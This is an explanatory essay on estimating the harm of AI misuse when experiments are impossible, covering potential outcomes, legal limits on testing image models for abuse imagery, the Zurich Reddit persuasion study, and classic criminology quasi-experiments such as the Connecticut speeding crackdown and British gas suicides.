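# Measuring the harm of AI misuse when experiments are barred

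## Why experiments on AI misuse are barred, and what a causal claim needs

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or sexual deepfakes (synthetic sexual images or videos of real people, made without their consent). Governments and AI companies often make claims about how much harm such misuse causes, and some of those claims are used to justify new laws. Researchers usually test causal claims with experiments, but they are not allowed to run experiments on most kinds of misuse. They are left with quasi-experiments, which estimate causal effects without random assignment. These usually rely on a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control, such as a law or a ban, that exposes some people or places and not others. Crime researchers developed many of these methods to study traffic laws and gun laws, long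 before generative AI existed.

### Two outcomes, one of them invisible

In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, generated sexualised images of people who had not agreed to them. Some countries banned it and Musk restricted the tool, according to a PBS summary on *Riana Pfefferkorn*, a policy researcher's profile page at Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Suppose a police force logs 40 reports of sexual deepfakes in the three months before a company launches a new image tool, and 70 in the three months after. The numbers are invented, but the situation is ordinary. The police would then need to work out whether the tool caused the extra 30 reports.

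An answer needs two numbers for the same area and the same three months. Call the number of reports with the tool available Y(1), and the number without it Y(0). The causal effect of the tool is the gap between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

Statisticians call the two numbers potential outcomes. The force has observed Y(1), which is 70, but nobody can observe Y(0), because the tool launched. Y(0) is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people or places without the event under study. The 40 reports from the previous quarter are a good estimate of Y(0) only if nothing else that affects reports changed in the meantime.

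The school year may have started in the same month, or a rival tool may have improved. Either would be a confounder, which is something else that affects the outcome and coincides with the event, so its effect can be mistaken for the event's. The force may also have put a simpler reporting form on its website. This would produce a reporting effect, which is a change in recorded harm caused by more reporting or detection rather than by more harm. If the form alone would have raised the count to 60, the tool's effect is 10 reports, not 30.

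Real counts have the same problem. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for child sexual abuse imagery, reported 426 AI-related cases in 2025, up from 199 in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technical problems of child safety, reports that the IWF's American counterpart received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, against 7,000 for 2023–2024. One count roughly doubled and the other grew about sixtyfold. The two bodies draw on different reporters, so the counts need not match, but offending itself is unlikely to have grown at both rates. Much of the difference probably comes from who reports and how hard they look.

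### What random assignment would do

Imagine, impossibly, that someone knows both potential outcomes for four towns.

| Town | Reports without the tool, Y(0) | Reports with the tool, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 44 | 4 |

The tool adds four reports everywhere. Now let the company launch first in C and D, because they are bigger and have more customers. A researcher who compares the towns sees an average of 39 reports where people have the tool and 15 where they do not, and concludes that the tool adds 24. The arithmetic behind the mistake is general. Writing E for an average,

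E[Y | tool] − E[Y | no tool] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | tool] + { E[Y(0) | tool] − E[Y(0) | no tool] }

The first term on the right is the true effect in the towns that got the tool, here 4. The term in curly brackets is the confounding, the difference between the two groups of towns that would have existed even without the tool, here 35 − 15 = 20. The researcher sees only the sum of the two terms.

Choosing the towns by lottery removes this bias on average. The six ways to draw two towns out of four give comparisons of −16, −6, 4, 4, 14 and 24, which average exactly 4, the true effect. Any one draw can still be badly wrong, so an experiment on four towns would be of little use. With several hundred towns, the large and small ones spread almost evenly over both groups, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and the researcher can calculate how big the remaining error is likely to be. The researcher doesn't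 have to list the confounders, because a lottery, unlike any other method, also balances the ones nobody thought of.

Even with a lottery, the comparison works only if use of the tool in one town doesn't affect the count in another. If someone in A uses the tool to make a picture of a victim in D, D's count rises although D never had the tool, and the comparison understates the effect. This is a serious limit for online crime, since offender and victim often live far apart and most products launch in a whole country at once.

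### Victims who cannot consent

In a drug trial, the people who take the drug bear the risk and consent to it. In an experiment on AI misuse, researchers would give the tool to would-be offenders, who might gladly agree to take part, but the harm would fall on people who had never heard of the study. Asking those people for consent first would meet the ethical objection but ruin the measurement, because people who expect a fake message are harder to fool.

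A team at the University of Zurich ran into this problem with a far milder harm than fraud. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They did not tell the forum's users or moderators. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the programmer Simon Willison, summarises the moderators' account, which gives these dates, and notes that the researchers read each comment before posting it. The stated purpose was benign. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the wider project was about AI's potential to "reduce polarization in value-based political discourse".

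404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots wrote more than a thousand comments, posing as people who included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. iAfrica reported that the instructions to the AI models falsely stated that users had given informed consent. It also reported the draft result that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often a reply led someone to mark their view as changed.

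Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the researchers, who then decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*. The university's ethics committee had warned beforehand that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding and the team did not follow the recommendations. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) adds that the lead researcher received a formal warning and that the university promised a stricter review process. Swissinfo noted that Facebook had drawn similar criticism in 2014 for secretly altering thousands of users' news feeds to see how their moods changed.

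The worst likely outcome of this study was an opinion changed by deceit, yet in practice the researchers lost the right to use their own data. A version in which the bots asked for money would have no chance of being allowed. The draft result would also have settled little. Human commenters choose which posts to answer, so comparing them with the bots is open to the same confounding as comparing big and small towns, and the rate at which people change their minds on a debate forum is a poor measure of harm.

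### Material that is illegal to make

For sexual images of children, the obstacle comes earlier, because a researcher may commit a crime just by testing whether a model can produce them, even if the test involves no victim or offender.

Software companies normally test a model by red teaming, which means attacking it on purpose to find its faults before others do. In the United States, they cannot test this way for abuse imagery because intentionally generating it with AI is illegal. Kale and colleagues describe what each group is allowed to do. Reporting hotlines may hold the material and train detection systems on it, but may not generate any. Developers may use digital fingerprints of known images, and may use more than that only in narrow cases. Only law enforcement may generate images to test a model, but it might lack the money or expertise to do so.

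Developers who test at all therefore use stand-ins. One worry is that a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography could combine the two. Kale and colleagues tested the principle by training image models on pictures of blond people and, separately, of people with glasses. The models could then draw blond people with glasses, though the training data contained no such pictures. The result makes the worry credible, but it doesn't measure how readily any commercial model would produce the illegal combination, and no legal experiment by the same researchers could.

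Several proposals would loosen the American rule. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test models for this purpose. She quoted Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford as saying that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a legal promise that testers who keep to set conditions will not face prosecution. Offenders could pose as safety staff to exploit such a promise, and Pfefferkorn would limit it to a company's own employees and contractors. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a good-faith safe harbour, but state laws can give only limited protection. Arkansas already has an exception for testing, and Mithani points out that it does not protect testers from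 the stricter federal law. AI companies' promises not to sue outside testers help even less because, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes, they cover civil but not criminal liability.

An American ruling of August 2026 gives a company's testing team very little protection. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg over child sexual abuse images he generated with the AI model Stable Diffusion, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The judges held that the First Amendment protects the possession of such images inside the home if they do not depict a particular child, as PACT's *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* explains. But a company's test takes place in an office and consists of generating the images. The trial judge had also let three other charges against Anderegg go forward, The Independent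 reported. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and Wölfel (2026) concluded in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that, under German law, developers and researchers responsible for a model may face criminal consequences for abuse imagery that its users generate.

The United Kingdom has begun to create a legal way to test AI models for this misuse. The older law made no exception for testing, so most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and its provision on testing, section 111, came into force on 29 June.

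Section 111 of the Act only gives a minister the power to make regulations, which would create a defence for people the minister has authorised to test. The defence can cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent, as well as child abuse imagery. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. According to the UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, individual authorisations need no such vote, and authorised testers who break their conditions could be fined. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations", and has been working with the Home Office on the safeguards. A British developer who generates an illegal image in a test has no defence under section 111 until the regulations exist and the developer is authorised under them.

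### Harms too large to try once

A trial compares how often something happens in two groups, so researchers must let it happen in both, often enough to tell the two rates apart. That would be unethical for a deliberate attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen. Such events are also rare, so even a researcher without scruples would wait a very long time for a usable sample.

The rules are less strict for experiments that can only reduce harm. A platform could apply a new deepfake filter to a random half of its uploads and compare complaints about the two halves. The unfiltered half would be no worse off than before. But the trial would measure the filter's effect, not how much harm AI has caused.

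### Three questions that sound alike

Arguments about AI misuse tend to run together three questions, each with its own Y(0).

To measure what AI lets an offender do, researchers need to compare how a person would do on a given task with AI and how the same person would do without it. They can sometimes test this in an experiment called an uplift trial, which uses a harmless substitute for the crime. The Zurich team's persuasion figures are also evidence of what AI lets an offender do, as would be the results of any authorised British test of an image model.

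Answering the question *how much harm has AI's availability caused?* means comparing the world as it is with one in which offenders did not have the tools. The harm depends on more than a model's capability. A model that can write excellent fraudulent emails may cause little extra fraud if the bottleneck for fraudsters is moving the stolen money. A mediocre model may cause a great deal of harm if it is free and thousands of teenagers have it on their phones.

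A study of how a law or platform change affected that harm compares two situations in which AI is present and only the law or the platform's rule differs.

People often treat an answer to the third question as an answer to the second, and an invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that without AI tools, people using ordinary photo editors would make fake sexual images of 20 victims a month in some country. With AI tools, the number of victims is 100. The police then close the most popular AI site, and the number drops to 90.

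A perfect study of the closure would find that it prevented 10 cases a month, while the harm from AI's availability is 80. Using the first number to estimate the second would understate the harm by a factor of eight, because most of the site's users moved to another one (displacement). Even if the closure had prevented no cases, the harm from AI would still be 80. A policy's effect can also be larger than the harm from AI. A tough new law against all fake sexual images might deter people who use photo editors too, and bring the total down to 10. The law would then have prevented 90 cases, more than AI had caused.

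### Marginal risk

The 20 cases that would have happened anyway are why researchers speak of marginal risk, the harm that a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Y(0) should therefore include the harm that people would do without AI. Fake sexual images would still exist without AI image tools, and without chatbots, fraudsters would still have search engines and many could write their own messages.

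The size of the marginal risk depends on which tools count as existing. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that people misused face-swapping programs for sexual images before the present generation of image models arrived. It dates the step change to 2021–2022, when developers released open-source models that anyone could download and alter. The marginal risk of AI image tools may therefore be large compared with 2020, while the marginal risk of one more commercial tool in 2026 may be close to nothing if offenders already have those open models on their own computers. Both statements can be true, and the company that launched the tool and campaigners who want it banned will each tend to quote the one that supports their case.

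Kale and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kapoor and others, describe an "immediate, quantifiable marginal risk" from AI-generated child abuse imagery. "Quantifiable" means the marginal risk could be measured, but the figures they give beside it are counts of reports and answers to surveys. In one of those surveys, 1 in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. This troubling figure measures how common the harm is, but on its own it does not show how many of the same teenagers would have suffered some other form of sexual harassment from the same classmates if deepfakes had not been available.

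A marginal effect can in principle be negative. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the argument that synthetic imagery might reduce harm on balance by drawing offenders away from images of real abuse. They note that offenders use the tools to make new images of known victims and to blackmail children who had never suffered abuse, and they argue that synthetic material may lead some people to offend who otherwise would not have. The first two points describe harm to identifiable children and do not depend on any statistical comparison. The third is a counterfactual claim about what those people would have done without the material, and the paper bases it on theories of offending. Its main evidence of harm comes from charity and industry reports. This caution seems right as a basis for policy, but it does not provide an estimate of the net effect, and an experiment to estimate it is unthinkable.

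### Substitutes for the lottery

Without random assignment, a researcher has to build a stand-in for Y(0) out of something observable. Three designs do most of the work:

- An interrupted time series compares an outcome after an event with the continuation of its earlier trend.
- Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that the event did not reach from the change in the group that it did.
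- Synthetic control builds the comparison from a weighted mix of unexposed places, chosen so that the mix matches the exposed place's past.

The police force with its 40 and 70 reports could use any of these methods. It could check whether reports were already rising before the launch, compare its reports with those from a neighbouring country where the tool was not on sale, or combine several such countries into a closer match. Each method replaces the lottery's guarantee with an assumption about what would have happened without the tool, and the force would have to defend that assumption with evidence from outside the calculation.

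## Crime research turns to policy changes, 1955–1989

In 1968 Donald Campbell, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and H. Laurence Ross, of the University of Denver's College of Law, published a detailed example of how to defend an assumption of this kind. They looked for every other possible cause of a success that a state governor had announced.

### Forty lives in Connecticut

Road accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut in 1955, a record for the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days, for 60 days after a second conviction, and indefinitely after a third. He appointed the local judges and threatened not to reappoint the lenient ones. In the first half of 1956 the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, up from 231 in the same period of 1955. Road deaths fell to 284 in 1956,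 and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving forty lives.

In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross (1968) extended this two-year comparison to cover 1951 to 1959, which made the fall of forty deaths much less remarkable. Deaths had risen by more than twice as much between 1954 and 1955, and they fell by almost as much in 1952, 1954 and 1958. But deaths did not rise in any year from 1956 to 1959, which was new.

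The big rise just before the crackdown creates a problem that statisticians call regression to the mean. Part of any extreme figure is usually luck, and luck rarely repeats, so a better year tends to follow a very bad one whatever the government does. If μ is the long-run average and r is the correlation between one year's deaths and the next year's, the expected count after a year with Y deaths is

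μ + r·(Y − μ)

With an invented average of 290 deaths and an r of 0.3, the forecast for the year after one with 324 deaths is about 300, a fall of 24 without any crackdown. Governors announce crackdowns after bad years, so this bias almost always makes crackdowns look more effective than they are. Campbell and Ross contrasted the crackdown with a tornado, whose effects are easier to study because the previous year's figures can't have caused it.

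They also compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts, using deaths per 100,000 people. The rate fell in all five states in 1956, and it fell more in Rhode Island than in Connecticut, which weakens the case that the crackdown caused that year's improvement. But over the next three years, Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the four other states together grew steadily. Regression to the mean, which can explain one good year after a bad one, does not plausibly explain a gap that keeps growing.

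Comparing Connecticut with neighbouring states could understate the effect of its speeding crackdown. Drivers from those states use Connecticut's roads, and if the crackdown led them to slow down at home too, it also saved lives in the comparison states. Distant states would avoid this problem, but they tend to have different weather and driving habits.

Glass (1968), in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown*, tested the monthly figures. In the version Glass considered most powerful, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Connecticut's, and in the state's favour, 5 to 7% of the time. Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had fallen steadily but that they had "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was the reason. The crackdown may well have saved lives, but any evidence that it did comes from the years after 1956, not from the forty saved lives that Ribicoff announced.

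Their other figures suggest that the law was softer in practice than on paper. Courts began acquitting a larger share of drivers charged with speeding. Before 1956 the state had almost never suspended anyone for driving on a suspended licence, but such cases soon made up 4 to 6 per cent of all suspensions.

### Campbell's rival explanations

Campbell and Ross held that the lack of random assignment damages a study only if someone can name a plausible alternative explanation for its result. Four of the alternatives on their list come up constantly in crime research:

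- Other events. The police start a burglary patrol in the same month that a court jails the town's busiest burglars.
- Existing trends. Burglary has been falling for years because households are buying better locks, so any scheme that starts in the middle of the decline will seem to work.
- Changed record-keeping. After Orlando Wilson reformed the Chicago police, recorded rates of most crimes rose dramatically, presumably because officers recorded more of what happened. Campbell and Ross warned that reforms very often come with new record-keeping, which makes it impossible to separate the two.
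- Regression to the mean. The police send extra officers to the ten streets with the most robberies last year. Robberies fall on most of them, and would have fallen if the officers had stayed at the station.

They added that publicity about the 1955 death toll might itself have made drivers more careful, and that small counts vary by chance. At the end of June 1956 Connecticut had 22 fewer deaths than a year before, but by early September the difference was one. Significance tests deal only with chance, so a test can show that a fall is too large to be luck without showing whether the patrol, the jailed burglars or the new locks caused it.

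Under this approach, critics must name a specific rival explanation and say which way it would bias the result. Campbell and Ross wrote that "any experiment is valid until proven invalid". This standard is generous because, unlike random assignment, a list of rival explanations deals only with the confounders somebody has written down. The method therefore depends on how well the researcher knows the police force, the law and the records.

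Research on policy changes also depends on officials who will release the records. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, reported repeated anecdotes about administrators trying to suppress unwelcome findings. He proposed that researchers evaluate alternative policies rather than individual administrators, because administrators who were being evaluated would sabotage the measurements.

### A line before and a line after

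The Connecticut study is an interrupted time series. Researchers now often analyse such a series with a segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the period before the event and another to the period after it:

Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·time since the event + error

Y is the outcome, such as the number of thefts in a month. "Time" counts months from the start of the series. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. "Time since the event" is 0 until the first month after the event and then goes up by one each month. The coefficients have these meanings:

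- b0 is the level at the start of the series.
- b1 is the monthly trend before the event.
- b2 is the immediate jump or drop when the event happens.
- b3 is the change in the monthly trend after the event.

The error is the difference between a month's figure and the line. Suppose a town's police start a new patrol in month 4. The figures in this example are invented and have no error, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

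| Month | Thefts | Earlier trend continued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 102 | – | – |
| 2 | 104 | – | – |
| 3 | 106 | – | – |
| 4 | 96 | 108 | −12 |
| 5 | 95 | 110 | −15 |
| 6 | 94 | 112 | −18 |
| 7 | 93 | 114 | −21 |

Here b0 is 100 and b1 is 2. Thefts drop by 12 at once, so b2 is −12. They then fall by 1 a month instead of rising by 2, so b3 is −3. The estimated effect in month 7 is b2 + 3·b3, or −21. Over the four months, the patrol prevents an average of 16.5 thefts a month. Simply comparing the averages before and after (103 and 94.5) gives a drop of only 8.5, because it doesn't account for the fact that thefts were rising.

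The third column is the counterfactual, and its accuracy depends on the line fitted to the months before the patrol. If the patrol does nothing, thefts might continue at 108, 110, 112 and 114. But suppose the police started it because month 3 was unusually bad, with 126 thefts. The line through the first four months would then rise by 8 a month and reach 152 by month 7. The regression would give an estimate of 20 thefts prevented in the patrol's first month and 38 in its fourth, even though the patrol had no effect. This is Ribicoff's problem again, and the formula makes it worse by extending a one-month spike into a rising trend. A longer series before the event helps because one unusual month then affects the line less. Researchers have since applied the same regression to cybercrime after ChatGPT's release, where it needs the same care.

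### Months that resemble their neighbours

Ordinary regression treats every month as a fresh piece of evidence. In crime data, a month with more thefts than the line predicts usually comes next to another such month, because the thief who was busy in March is still at large in April. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and a simple version of it is

error this month = ρ·(error last month) + new noise

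where ρ (rho) measures how much carries over. For estimating an average, n months of such data are worth roughly n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent months. If ρ is 0.5, four years of monthly figures are worth about 16 months. An analyst who ignores this will be too confident, and Campbell and Ross warned that the usual tests then find too many significant changes. Glass's method estimated the carry-over from the data and allowed for it.

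Seasonality is a pattern that repeats every year. If thieves take more bicycles in summer, a prevention scheme that starts in October will seem to have reduced thefts by January, even if it had no effect. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier, as Ribicoff did, removes most of the seasonal pattern. A regression can do the same with an extra term for each calendar month, but estimating those terms requires several years of data.

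None of these corrections protects against another event in the same month, but a comparison series can if that event would have affected both places. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) gives the example of new driving laws in the early 1980s. Trends in road deaths changed in San Diego and Arizona, but there was no comparable change around the same dates in El Paso, Texas, which had no new law.

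### Helmet fines and stolen motorcycles

A measure can reduce the offence it targets without reducing overall harm, because the harm may move to another place, method or platform. This is called displacement. A thief, for example, may choose another street, hour or target, or commit a different crime. Most criminologists of the 1970s expected a lot of displacement because they attributed crime to offenders' psychological or social problems, which a better lock would not fix.

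West Germany unintentionally tested this expectation. It required riders of faster motorcycles to wear helmets from January 1976 and extended the rule to slower ones in July 1978, but set no penalty until it introduced on-the-spot fines in August 1980. After that, anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse and rode off without a helmet was likely to attract attention.

Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, examined police records for 1972 to 1986. Thefts per registered motorcycle did not change in response to the two stages without penalties, but began to fall after the fines were introduced. By 1986 the rate was less than 40 per cent of its 1980 level. Helmet laws had already had a similar side effect elsewhere. In London, motorcycle thefts fell from 5,280 in the year before the law of June 1973 to 3,997 in the year after. In the Netherlands,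 the share of national survey respondents who said they had suffered such a theft fell from 10.0 per cent in 1974 to 6.4 per cent in 1975, the year of the Dutch law.

The German decline was gradual, so the fines changed the slope (b3) more than the level (b2). This evidence is a little weaker because other slow changes could also produce a gradual decline. Mayhew and colleagues presumed that enforcement tightened and that news of it spread. They also considered several rival explanations. The falling number of teenagers should have reduced other thefts too, but these rose by 21 per cent. Motorcycle registrations did not increase after 1980, so wider ownership had not reduced the need to steal one.

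They looked for displacement in thefts of cars and bicycles, the obvious substitutes for someone who wants a joyride or a way home at night. *Step 49*, a guide for crime analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000. Even if every extra car theft was a displaced motorcycle theft, displacement to cars would account for only 6 per cent of the decline, and car thefts had risen by a similar amount in the seven years before the fines. Bicycle thefts jumped in 1981 and 1982 but by 1986 were more than 50,000 below their 1980 level. This drop is hard to interpret because around 1983–84 household insurance stopped covering bicycles, which gave victims less reason to report a theft, and better locks came on the market.

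The study's one gap is that it did not check whether motorcycle thieves switched to other kinds of theft. These thefts rose from 1.86 million to 2.26 million, an increase of 400,000, easily enough to hide 100,000 displaced offences. Mayhew and colleagues did not look at them because they thought other crimes differed too much from motorcycle theft in risk, skill and reward. That is plausible for a young man who wanted a ride home, but it is a claim about motives that the theft counts cannot confirm.

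### The change in domestic gas

The other study concerns suicide. Until the 1960s the gas in British homes contained carbon monoxide, which is poisonous. To save money, suppliers then changed how they made gas and later switched to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide.

Annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) attributed the fall to the change in the gas supply. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975. In 2012, Clarke wrote that deaths from gas had fallen year by year with its carbon monoxide content, a pattern few rival explanations could match.

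Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already checked several rival explanations, including a change in the international classification of causes of death, an example of Campbell's record-keeping problem. He thought a simple causal explanation was likely and that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced the pattern. But he also found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups.

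Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* gives counts that allow a rough estimate of displacement. Between 1958 and 1977, suicides by gas fell by 2,629, from 2,637 to 8, while suicides by all other methods rose by 1,275, from 2,661 to 3,936. Total suicides therefore fell by 1,354. If the whole increase in other methods was displacement, it offset 48 per cent of the reduction in gas suicides. Displacement was smaller if suicides by other methods would have risen anyway, and larger if they would have fallen.

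The size of the fall also depends on the years chosen. Total suicides fell by 35 per cent from 1963 to 1975, but 1963 had the most suicides of any year in the period and 1975 the fewest. From 1958 to 1977 the fall was 26 per cent. The gas supply had a large effect by either measure, but the better-known 35 per cent figure is partly due to its start and end years.

### What incomplete displacement proved

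Both cases impressed people partly because nobody had intended the result. German legislators wanted fewer road deaths and gas companies wanted cheaper fuel. Neither group was responding to a bad year for thefts or suicides, so the bias that spoiled Ribicoff's claim is hardly a concern. The theory that the cases contradicted was also easy to contradict. If opportunity decides only when and where people offend, displacement should be complete, so finding that only half of offences were displaced would be enough to refute the theory. Clarke and Mayhew also inferred that if removing an opportunity can prevent an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should prevent crimes with weaker motives.

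Findings about suicide may not carry over to crime. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, note that many suicide attempts are impulsive, so a delay can save a life. A professional thief, however, will still need money after a delay. Mayhew and colleagues expected fines for riding without a helmet to do little about people who stole motorcycles for profit, since those thieves could bring a helmet.

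Critics had a good counter-example from the same group of researchers. Clarke, Hough and colleagues (1976), in *Home Office Research Study No 34*, had studied steering-column locks, which Britain made compulsory on new cars in the early 1970s. New cars fell from 20.9 per cent of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft hardly changed, because thieves took nearly identical older cars without the locks. West Germany required the locks on both old and new cars, so thieves had no such substitute, and car theft fell at once and stayed lower.

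Other critics objected that the approach ignored the root causes of crime, such as deprivation. Clarke recalled an early reviewer who compared the approach to "playing with one's toes". The objection about root causes concerns what governments should do about crime and does not bear on whether motorcycle thefts fell.

Evidence from other countries was a more serious problem for the gas study. Total suicides did not fall in Scotland or the Netherlands when their gas supplies changed. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that suicide was rising there for other reasons, which masked the benefit, but conceded that their figures did not refute displacement. Lester reports later analyses that found displacement in the Netherlands but none apparent in Scotland. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (2000) found that in England and Wales, other methods partly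 offset the reduction among women and younger men, with little sign of this among older men.

Lim and colleagues compared 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines in different countries. If people had switched methods one for one, the slope relating changes in suicides by the restricted method to changes in suicides by other methods would have been −1. The estimate was −0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. They concluded that the increases in suicides by other methods mostly reflected unrelated trends. Yet for gas, suicides by other methods rose in 8 of the 13 countries where they could calculate the change, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether such a rise came from people switching methods or from a separate upward trend. Only 4 of the 62 studies they reviewed used an interrupted time series.

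Later crime research has mostly supported Clarke's view. He cites a 2009 review of 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime, in which 68 found no displacement and none found complete displacement. These totals depend on where the evaluators looked. A study that counts only the nearest substitutes will miss an offender who switched to something else, as the German study would have missed a motorcycle thief who took up shoplifting.

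## Gun-carrying laws and difference-in-differences, 1997–2004

A right-to-carry law requires the authorities to issue a concealed-handgun permit to any adult who meets fixed conditions, such as having no serious criminal record. Nine American states had such a law in 1986, and 31 had one in 1996. Supporters expected these laws to deter criminals, since any victim might be armed. Opponents expected more arguments to end in shootings and more criminals to carry guns. Both effects are plausible, so the dispute was about which was larger.

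McDowall, Loftin and Wiersema compared murders in large urban areas of Florida, Mississippi and Oregon before and after those states passed their laws. They found no sign that the laws reduced murder and some evidence that gun murders increased. John Lott and David Mustard, economists then at the University of Chicago, objected that the study covered only five cities and did not use the same period for each. Comparing states that passed a law with states that did not can remove the effect of a national crime wave.

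### Subtracting one change from another

Difference-in-differences makes this comparison with one formula:

effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without the law)

Suppose reports of an offence rise from 100 to 130 in a place that passes a law, and from 50 to 70 in a place that doesn't. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second rise from the first, (130 − 100) − (70 − 50) = 10, so the law seems to have added 10 reports.

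This calculation assumes that without the law, reports in the place that adopted it would also have risen by 20. But the other place started with half as many reports, so its 20 extra reports were a rise of 40 per cent. If reports in the place with the law would otherwise have risen by the same percentage, they would have reached 140, and the law prevented 10 reports.

| Assumed growth without the law | Expected reports | Actual reports | Effect of the law |
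|---|---|---|---|
| Same number (+20) | 120 | 130 | +10 |
| Same percentage (+40%) | 140 | 130 | −10 |

A researcher can't determine from the data which assumption is right, and larger counts would only make both answers more precise. The gap between the two answers is the growth in the comparison place multiplied by (ratio of the starting levels − 1), here 20 × (100/50 − 1) = 20. It disappears only if both places start at the same level or the comparison place doesn't change, which is a good reason to look for comparison places with similar starting levels.

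Both versions rest on parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups would have changed alike without the event. With Y(0) again standing for the outcome without the law, the assumption in its same-number form is

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | law] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | no law]

The groups don't have to be alike at the start, because subtracting each group's earlier level removes any fixed difference, such as the one between the large and small towns in the earlier example. But if something other than the law makes one group change faster, the estimate will include that extra change as part of the law's effect. Similar trends before the law make the assumption more believable but cannot prove it.

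The choice between numbers and percentages also matters with real data. Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence*, illustrate this with Ohio, which passed its law in 2004. Ohio's average rate of violent crime fell from 432 per 100,000 people before the law to 326 after it, while the average in the comparison states fell from 617 to 417. If Ohio's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same amount as the comparison states' rate, the law added 94 crimes per 100,000 people. If it would have fallen by the same percentage, the law added about 34. Ben-Michael and colleagues advise against trusting the first estimate, because crime in Ohio had begun to fall more slowly than in the comparison states about ten years before the law. This earlier difference is also a reason to doubt the second estimate.

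### 3,054 counties and ten new laws

Lott and Mustard (1997), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, used annual crime figures for 1977 to 1992 from all over the United States. Their data covered 3,054 counties, and ten states adopted right-to-carry laws during the period, from Maine in 1985 to Montana in 1991. To combine so many places and dates they used a regression of this form:

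ln(Y) = place effect + year effect + δ·law + β·controls + error

Y is a county's crime rate in a given year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The place effect is a constant for each county that accounts for anything about it that stays the same over time, and the year effect accounts for changes that all counties share. "Law" is 1 if a right-to-carry law is in force and 0 otherwise. The controls are measured characteristics such as income, population density and the ages of residents. The coefficient δ (delta) is the estimated effect of the law, so a δ of −0.05 means about 5 per cent less crime.

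With two places, two years and no controls, this regression is ordinary difference-in-differences on logarithms. In the invented example, δ is ln(130/100) − ln(70/50), or −0.074, a fall of about 7 per cent from an expected 140 to 130. Lott and Mustard therefore chose the same-percentage assumption by using logarithms.

Lott and Mustard estimated that if every state without a right-to-carry law had adopted one in 1992, the country would have had each year about 1,500 fewer murders, over 4,000 fewer rapes, over 11,000 fewer robberies and over 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults. An earlier version, Lott and Mustard (1996), estimated that the laws reduced murder by 8.5 per cent, rape by 5 per cent and aggravated assault by 7 per cent. Politicians and the National Rifle Association soon cited the work to argue for more such laws.

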